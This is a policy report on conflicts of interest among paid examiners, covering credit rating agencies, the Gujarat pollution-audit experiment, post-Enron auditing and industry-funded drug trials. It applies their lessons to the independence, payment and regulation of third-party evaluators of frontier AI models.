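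But charging investors does not guarantee accurate ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. An agency's standards and skill seem to matter at least as much as who pays it.

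Investors can also want inflated ratings. Some must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so they benefit when a risky bond that pays high interest gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would help such investors. If this is right, rules that rely on ratings create a reason to inflate them no matter who pays for them.

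Replacing issuer-pays is also commercially difficult. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) uses a model to argue that investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but do not take over the market, partly because other investors can benefit from those ratings without paying. The same problem helped end the old investor-pays arrangement around 1970.

### What the reforms left in place

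After the crisis, governments changed a good deal about how the agencies work but mostly left issuers to choose and pay them.

| Reform | What it did | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act (US, 2010) | Created an SEC office to inspect agencies and told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules | Issuers still choose and pay |
| Assignment of raters | The Senate voted for a board to assign agencies to complex products; the final Dodd-Frank Act asked the SEC to study the idea | The SEC reported in 2012 but did not adopt it |
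| SEC Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009 | Gives other agencies the data that a hired agency receives on a complex product, so that they can publish their own ratings | Nobody pays for the extra ratings |
| EU rotation rule (2013) | Generally limits an agency to four years of rating repackaged securities from the same source | Excludes ordinary corporate bonds and most other debt |
| Legal settlements | S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 | No change in who pays |

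Soon after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the law had done little to change the agencies' main conflict of interest, which is that the issuers they rate also pay them. The proposal to assign agencies to issuers would have done the most to reduce this conflict, because an issuer that cannot choose its agency cannot reward one for generous ratings. Opponents worried that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would treat the assignment as a government endorsement.

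Rule 17g-5 was a sensible attempt to make it more likely that bad ratings would be exposed, by giving other agencies access to the data behind them. Agencies have made little use of the rule because analyzing a complex product is expensive and nobody pays for an uninvited rating, so access to the data was not enough.

Some evidence supports rotation. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. If the agencies had simply come to understand these clients better, the companies with better ratings would have defaulted less often. But rotation also means that a new agency has to learn about the client from the beginning. The EU rule covers too little of the market to show which effect is larger.

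The settlements do not seem to have changed agencies' behavior, at least for the loans that Herpfer and Maturana studied. Agencies were as reluctant to impose costly downgrades after the settlements as before, and the pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The size of the penalties may partly explain this. If S&P had put the chance of its eventual settlement at 10 percent, the expected cost would have been about $138 million, when the three largest agencies together earned over $6 billion a year.

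The same problems have recently returned in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. US life insurers have bought large amounts of this debt, and its ratings help determine how much capital they must hold. Many of the ratings are private, so outsiders cannot compare them with other agencies' opinions or check them against defaults.

In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that insurers' reliance on smaller rating agencies could lead to inflated ratings. A month later Colm Kelleher, chairman of the Swiss bank UBS, compared this reliance to shopping for ratings before the 2008 crisis. Kelleher had an interest in saying this because banks compete with private lenders, but the earlier evidence shows the most inflation under the conditions he described. Egan-Jones, which once seemed to offer an alternative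 to the issuer-pays model, is now a prominent rater of private credit.

American insurance regulators have responded by checking some ratings themselves. Since January 2026, staff at their national association have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three or more notches (one notch is a single step, such as from A to A-). This gives someone outside the deal the data and authority to disagree, though the conflict of interest remains.

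### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The comparison fits best for commercial evaluators that depend on a few frontier AI companies. A testing firm with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left, while a rating agency with a thousand corporate clients would lose very little. The testing firm is therefore in a similar position to a rating agency that relied on a few investment banks for its mortgage business.

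AI models also resemble CDOs more than ordinary bonds because they are new, change quickly, and are understood by few outsiders. A developer that knows which tests an evaluator uses can train its model to do well on them, much as banks could design CDOs around the agencies' software. Researchers found moderate bias in ratings of corporate bonds and very large bias in ratings of CDOs. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports that over 30 years, 1.8 percent of corporate bonds with an A rating from Moody's defaulted, compared with 27.2 percent of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Much of that difference came from a single crisis, but it still shows that the same grade can carry very different risks for a familiar product and a new one.

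Legal rules may increase the pressure. Many bond issuers could not sell their debt without a rating, whereas frontier companies can mostly choose whether to use outside evaluators. That will change when Illinois's audits become compulsory in 2028. Connecticut's pilot gives a favorable finding some weight in court, which makes the finding worth money even if few people believe it. Herpfer and Maturana cite a model by Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) in which regulators' reliance on ratings can itself lead to inflated ratings.

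Officials may be especially easy to mislead. Herpfer and Maturana found that when a rating agency's conflict of interest was one standard deviation larger, the banks that made the loans charged a margin over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6 percent (not 6 percentage points) larger. Mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans later did not demand the same compensation, although the loan contracts contained the information. An AI company's own researchers, like the original lenders, probably know how much a limited evaluation leaves out, but an official who reads only its conclusion is more like the later investors.

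The comparison is weaker for METR and government institutes because they don't earn fees from the companies they examine. They may fear losing access instead, and a company's cooperation can take the place of the fee in the model. But the rating studies measured the effects of money, not access, so the finding that rating agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade a client can't be used to estimate METR's willingness to criticize a company.

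AI evaluation also has no common scale. One evaluator may report how often a model completes hacking tasks, and another may say that a company's safety argument is inadequate. A company therefore can't shop for the equivalent of an AAA rating, but it can shop for an evaluator whose usual tests suit its model. The lack of a scale also makes bias harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies because both had graded the same bonds on similar scales. If several auditors of AI companies start issuing pass or fail verdicts on the same standard, researchers could compare how often each one passes its clients, and so could companies choosing an auditor.

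The most important difference is that AI has no equivalent of the record of defaults. After the financial crisis, a Senate panel suggested that the SEC rank rating agencies by accuracy, Insurance Journal reported. A government could not yet do this for evaluators that assess the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator says that each model it approves has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, when the true chance is one in 100. Even with 10 such models in use for five years, there would be a 61 percent chance of no disaster, in which case the evaluator would appear right despite having understated the risk by a factor of ten.

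Some AI findings are easier to check. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards block dangerous requests, users may prove it wrong within days of release. Other evaluators can repeat a test of a publicly available model, as Epoch did when it retested OpenAI's o3. An evaluator therefore risks its reputation if it gets such claims wrong. That risk is much smaller for a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, which is the kind of claim governments most need to be able to trust.

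## Which changes to payment and selection have made examiners more accurate?

The best available evidence on how to make paid examiners more accurate comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The pollution regulator there let researchers change who chose and paid the auditors at a randomly chosen half of a group of factories, and then measure the pollution themselves. Credit ratings offer no comparable evidence, because governments still let borrowers choose and pay their rating agencies after the financial crisis.

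### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered many of the state's more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air emissions and wastewater.

The court's rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These rules didn't produce honest audits. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, many auditors probably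 didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system, and the rest moved to a new one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed at about $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements of a random 20 percent of readings |
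| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, known as back-checks, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment they also checked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the old and new systems.

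Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, when only 19 percent were. A reading just below the limit suits a dishonest auditor because it makes the plant look compliant without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

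The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the new rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

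Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, describes this as a 28 percent cut. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the old system affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

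Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did only when the regulator was likely to act on them, and it rarely punished small violations severely. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

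### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because auditors' pollution readings in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But this only compares readings before and after the bonus began, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump.

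Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have helped much, because without back-checks an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. The other parts also seem to depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from replacing an honest auditor with a lenient one, but doesn't make a lazy auditor take measurements. Back-checks can expose false readings, but if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get hired. A government that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't expect false reports to fall by 80 percent.

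Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed amount for the audit. The researchers had cautioned that the benefits might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. J-PAL doesn't report whether auditors have remained as accurate as they were in the experiment.

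India has since adopted part of the model nationally. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, so it is unclear how many audits will be randomly assigned.

### Financial auditing after Enron

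American reforms of financial auditing changed less and had weaker effects. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues note that it had been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore lose consulting income as well as audit fees if it upset Enron, and it was auditing some work it had helped design.

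Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of the company's board now has to choose the auditor, rather than the managers. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

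Researchers have found little evidence that consulting fees were corrupting audits. In 2002 Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found no consistent link between companies having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial computer systems or for internal auditing, two services Congress had banned auditors from selling to the companies they audit. The ban may still have been sensible, because companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways that hide its effect, and investors may reasonably distrust an auditor with a large consulting contract even if its audits are sound.

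The evidence on changing audit partners is mixed. In a 2014 study of Chinese audits, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This suggests people take more care when a colleague is about to review their work. But in 2021 Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, using PCAOB data, found that the quality of American audits didn't decline the longer a partner stayed, and that a new partner brought little benefit. This may be because the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

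Inspection has the best support of the three. Some countries used to block the PCAOB from inspecting their audit firms. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspectors may have had laxer auditing for other reasons, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors are more careful when someone may check their work.

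Inspection has limits too. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies didn't seem to find the PCAOB's published reports useful for judging the quality of audit firms. Brundage and colleagues add that inspectors have repeatedly complained that auditors are careless and follow procedures without thinking about larger problems. Inspections also work less well when auditors know which audits will be inspected. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired were among those involved.

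### When drug companies pay for trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and others, combined 75 papers that compared these trials with trials funded in other ways. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of this evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

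The industry studies were as good as other studies at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, so a reader who checks only a study's methods could miss the bias.

Companies might also get favorable results because they choose to test promising drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, but the choice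 of drug can't easily explain the wider pattern.

Unpublished trials seem to be an important part of the explanation. Suppose a company runs 20 trials comparing its drug with an equally good one, and 10 happen to favor its own. If it publishes all 10 and only two of the others, 83 percent of the published trials will favor its drug, even though every trial was run honestly.

### Registering a study before the results are known

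Trial registration is meant to prevent this without replacing the funder. Researchers publicly record what they will measure before they know the result, so others can see if they never publish the trial's results or change the question afterward.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials supported by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance. Drug companies gave money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, so removing industry support can't explain the change.

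About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. Without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main result. Registration is therefore a plausible cause of the decline, but a comparison of two periods can't prove it, because newer drugs may also have offered smaller improvements over existing care.

Other studies disagree about how much registration helps. Decker and Ottaviani's *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* found a suspicious jump in the results of unregistered drug trials at a salient threshold, which suggests that some researchers adjusted their analysis or reporting. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that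 companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

Compliance was also slow. *Registration of published randomized trials* found that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015. Recent trials still usually favor their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favorable results in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Doctors may cite successful trials more often, which would raise both figures.

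Registration would be easy to copy in AI. Before testing a model, an evaluator could file its research questions, its methods and the date by which it will publish, while keeping the test questions secret until later. An official could then notice if the report was missing. The evaluator would still need the right to publish, and a company could still influence which research questions went into the plan.

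### Why disclosing a conflict can backfire

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but experiments suggest that it can make advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jars up close suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

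Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this conflict, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

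The same researchers found similar effects in 2011 with estimates of house prices. Other experiments have been less discouraging. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found neither harm nor benefit from disclosure in their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. Advisers who would have had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they then gave better advice.

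These experiments mostly involved short games with small payments. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, and officials, unlike the guessers, can get a second opinion. Disclosure is still worth requiring, since officials can't respond to ties they don't know about. But officials shouldn't assume they can correct for the bias in a conflicted evaluator's report. Disclosure is likely to help more if it leads evaluators to give up their ties or officials to find an examiner without any.

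### Who else could pay AI evaluators?

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, lists parties that could pay for audits instead of the auditee, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI. The paper doesn't recommend a payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and it calls for more research. This is reasonable, since the Gujarat experiment tested one package of changes on a very different kind of audit. Readers can still ask who could put pressure on the evaluator under each proposal.

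Under a plan from Tech Policy Press, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund.

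No single company could dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report, which is an improvement. But the companies, though competitors, share an interest in evaluators who don't delay releases, and together they could still influence the fund by helping to decide who runs it or which evaluators qualify. If payment were voluntary, a large contributor could also threaten to leave. With four equal contributors, one departure would reduce the fund's income by a quarter.

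A compulsory levy run by a regulator would remove companies' threat to leave. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $20 million from a company with revenue of $20 billion, twice the American center's reported annual budget. The PCAOB is already funded in a similar way, since listed companies have to pay for it whether or not they like its inspections.

The regulator would then hold the power over evaluators. If officials chose the evaluator for each job, they could favor those who shared the government's views, and evaluators who wanted more work would have a reason to please them. Companies could also lobby lawmakers to cut the levy or replace the regulator's leaders. A fixed rate, an independent board and a published method for choosing evaluators would make both kinds of pressure harder to apply.

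An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so it has a reason to hire an accurate examiner. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention. Two of them are from the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from such a system, but their argument is sound within its limits.

An insurer has a financial reason to assess risk accurately only up to the limit of its policy. If a policy covers up to $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one. Insurers therefore have the least reason to investigate the extreme risks that most worry governments. AI companies could also pressure evaluators indirectly by choosing insurers whose evaluators are more lenient. Tech Policy Press considers strong liability laws necessary because insurers have little to lose if AI companies don't have to pay for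 the harm they cause.

**Public funding.** Governments can fund evaluation through their own institutes or through grants to private evaluators. This removes the companies' financial power over evaluators but leaves evaluators exposed to pressure from ministers, as the pause in the American center's publications showed. Private evaluators with government grants might have more freedom to publish, but they could lose the next grant. Multi-year budgets and a legal right to publish without a minister's approval would help.

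**Random assignment from an accredited pool** has the best evidence of these options. A public body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a random draw would match them with companies. A company couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator or reward one with more work. The money could come from any of the sources above, including a fixed fee from the company, as in Gujarat today.

Companies would shift their pressure to the body that decides which evaluators qualify. They could lobby it to exclude a critical evaluator or admit a lenient one. They could also still offer evaluators jobs or hinder an inspection by delaying access.

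The small number of AI evaluators is a greater problem. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms taking the same kinds of measurements, whereas AI evaluators specialize in different risks. If five accredited teams could test a model's hacking abilities and three had ties to the company, only two would be left in the draw. Longer assignments might also suit AI better, because a new team needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing.

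Any of these arrangements could include back-checks, in which a second team, paid separately, repeats a random fifth of the first team's tests. The first team would not know in advance which tests would be repeated. For a project the size of Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, which would cost over $900,000 at AVERI's rates, this might add about $180,000. The company would have to keep the same version of the model available, since a change to the model could make even an honest second result differ. Back-checks would work well for tests of hacking skill or of safeguards, but less well for a judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely, because there is nothing to measure again. For such judgments, a second team could examine the same evidence and write down its conclusion before seeing the first team's.

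## What do current standards and laws demand of AI evaluators?

No current law on frontier AI copies Gujarat's random assignment or its central fund. Companies still choose most of their outside evaluators, and existing rules are meant to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Evaluators, AI companies and governments have each written such rules, but only some are enforceable.

### The evaluators' own standard

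In December 2025 eight organizations launched the AI Evaluator Forum and published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Dave and colleagues list the founders as Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, AVERI, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University. Transluce's invitation to the launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists Conrad Stosz among the speakers. Stosz, a former acting director of the American government's testing center, now works at Transluce and is the first listed author of the standard.

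SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published a point-by-point account of how it follows AEF-1:

| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests versions close to the one the company will release, asks for versions without safety filters, and reports access that was too limited |
| Money | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, never accepts pay that depends on results, and discloses funding or the lack of it |
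| Control | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports |
| Disclosure | Names the tests, tools and settings it used, and how long it had access |
| Redaction | Removes dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but not findings that a company dislikes |

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family directly own equity in the company under evaluation. This wording appears to leave out indirect interests, such as owning shares through a fund or working for a nonprofit that expects donations from the company's shareholders.

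The ban on pay that depends on results is sensible but easy to obey. Few companies would write a contract that pays an evaluator only for favorable results, since a leaked copy would discredit the evaluation. The ban also doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being hired again.

SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 by keeping some tasks entirely private and regularly comparing models' results on those tasks with their results on the others. It also gives companies only summary scores, so they can't see which tasks their models failed and train on them. These precautions address the problem that Epoch AI faced when OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's solutions.

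Most public evidence of compliance comes from the evaluators themselves. SecureBio has published its own reports on some models, including GPT-5.5, and METR included the AEF-1 checklist in its Frontier Risk Report. These disclosures allow some outside checking, as Bak-Coleman's criticism of METR's checklist showed. But outsiders can't see the contracts, and SecureBio promises its own report only when it considers publication appropriate. If no report appears, readers won't know whether the findings were dangerous to publish or just awkward.

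### Stricter rules from would-be auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose stronger rules for a future auditing profession. Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the companies they audit, and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors in either direction.

The waiting period would cover cases that AEF-1's checklist misses, such as the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it. It would also have a bigger drawback in AI than in accounting, where rules change slowly enough that an accountant who waits two years still knows the subject. An engineer who leaves a frontier company for that long may return to find that it has replaced its models, safeguards and most of its testing methods.

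The paper also discusses limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client, which are around 10 to 15 percent in other fields. At 15 percent, an auditor needs at least seven clients, and at 10 percent it needs at least ten. An auditor with four equally large frontier clients would have to earn at least 40 percent of its revenue elsewhere to meet the higher limit, or 60 percent to meet the lower one. There are too few frontier companies for a specialist to meet either limit without taking on other kinds of work.

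Even a contract worth millions would be a tiny part of a large consultancy's revenue, so the consultancy could easily meet the limit without being independent. Accenture, for example, is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude models to business customers. Accenture could therefore pass a revenue test and still have a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe. A revenue limit works best alongside a ban on other business with the same company. Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to this, saying that evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

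Standard contracts would make evaluator shopping harder. At present, a company could offer three evaluators a contract that lets it delete whatever it likes, and hire the only one that accepts. If every evaluator had to use the same terms, the company would gain nothing by looking for the most compliant one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that contracts cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. It also recommends rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with the company, and warns against giving a developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records.

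To enforce such requirements, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body, which might check quality by reviewing a random selection of evaluations, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Approval would also be limited to particular subjects, so a team qualified to assess AI classroom tutors couldn't automatically assess hacking risks.

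Many people behind these proposals could gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors. Eight work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI or the product certifier UL Solutions, and five more work at AVERI. According to the paper, its authors don't all endorse every claim, and their organizations don't necessarily endorse any.

This interest is a good reason to be skeptical when the authors say the world needs more audits, but a weaker reason to doubt their conflict-of-interest rules, most of which would burden auditors. A ban on equity, for example, would cost some of the authors' colleagues money. But strict rules can also keep out competitors, so an official should ask which firms each rule would exclude.

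### Guidance from companies and governments

The industry's guidance leaves more to developers, who decide when a third-party assessment is worthwhile and how deep it should go. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use these assessments "where appropriate" and lists three purposes: to confirm a company's safety claims, to add methodological independence and to supply expertise the company lacks.

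Some of this discretion makes sense, because a small update to a model may not need an outside review. But guidance that asks for a review only "where appropriate" lets the company decide, and a company that is worried about a model has the most reason to avoid one.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) covers how to assess models' capabilities and safeguards, and how to tell whether a test is valid. Good methods are valuable whoever pays for the work, but they can't replace rules on conflicts of interest, because an evaluator can run a valid test and still choose a convenient question or withhold the result.

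In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued best practices for third-party evaluators. Its ten members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of measurement. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, not work such as METR's review of Anthropic's argument that its models were safe.

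National institutes wrote companion papers. One of them, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators document their methods, the exact version of the system they tested and the main sources of error. It would let them withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, compromise safety or make the test less valid. Companies have often insisted on broader grounds for withholding information. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could remove almost any information that wasn't already public.

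France's institute considered what evaluators should do first when they lack time, computing power or access. Its advice, as the UK AI Security Institute summarizes it, is to start with the decision the evaluation is supposed to inform. Knowing that decision also helps in judging independence. If a government has to decide whether to allow a model's release, and a company offers an evaluator three weeks to study something else, the mismatch is visible before testing begins.

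### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of serious harm on a large scale. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The company picks the evaluator, who must have relevant expertise and adequate security, and be willing to protect confidential information.

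The code exempts a company from using an external evaluator in two main cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that relies on this second exemption has to treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty about the model's risk.

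Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Retesting a nearly identical model wastes the time of scarce experts, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But the company makes the first judgment about whether two models are similar, which an outsider should check. A company could also offer such poor terms that no good evaluator applies. Regulators should therefore ask to see the terms, as well as proof that the company advertised them.

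It was still unclear in mid-2026 how independent an evaluator had to be. In June the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications evaluators should have under the code. The Commission's AI Office wanted people who had evaluated such models or written prominently on the subject. Their involvement will probably make the rules practical, but it also means evaluators are helping to decide who qualifies as an evaluator.

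Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The appointed experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one they examine. Read strictly, this would bar Epoch AI's staff from assessing an Anthropic model while Epoch works for OpenAI. The rule guards against bias in favor of a rival but leaves fewer experts to choose from.

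The Commission's powers matter most for access. The AI Act mentions access through the interfaces software developers use and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group for strong AI regulation, reports that draft rules from April also included a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the company gives its own employees. An evaluator with such rights wouldn't need to worry, as METR does, about the company's goodwill.

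The EU's Digital Services Act already has a more precise test of independence for another industry. It requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. No auditor may do the job for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. Platforms still choose their auditors, so repeat business remains a concern. But the rules show that lawmakers can put a waiting period and a time limit into a technology law before the auditing profession matures.

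### What American states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain in their published safety plans what part outsiders play in assessing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company has to disclose its use of evaluators but doesn't have to submit to an audit, so these laws don't need a strict test of evaluators' independence.

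The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor also has a right to materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

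This test would catch some of the ties described in earlier cases but might miss others. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but it could audit Anthropic's rival OpenAI. If Thrive Capital becomes a major investor in both OpenAI and Irregular, the ban may not apply, because neither company would own a share of the other. It is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepts, would count as a financial interest or as a kind of fee.

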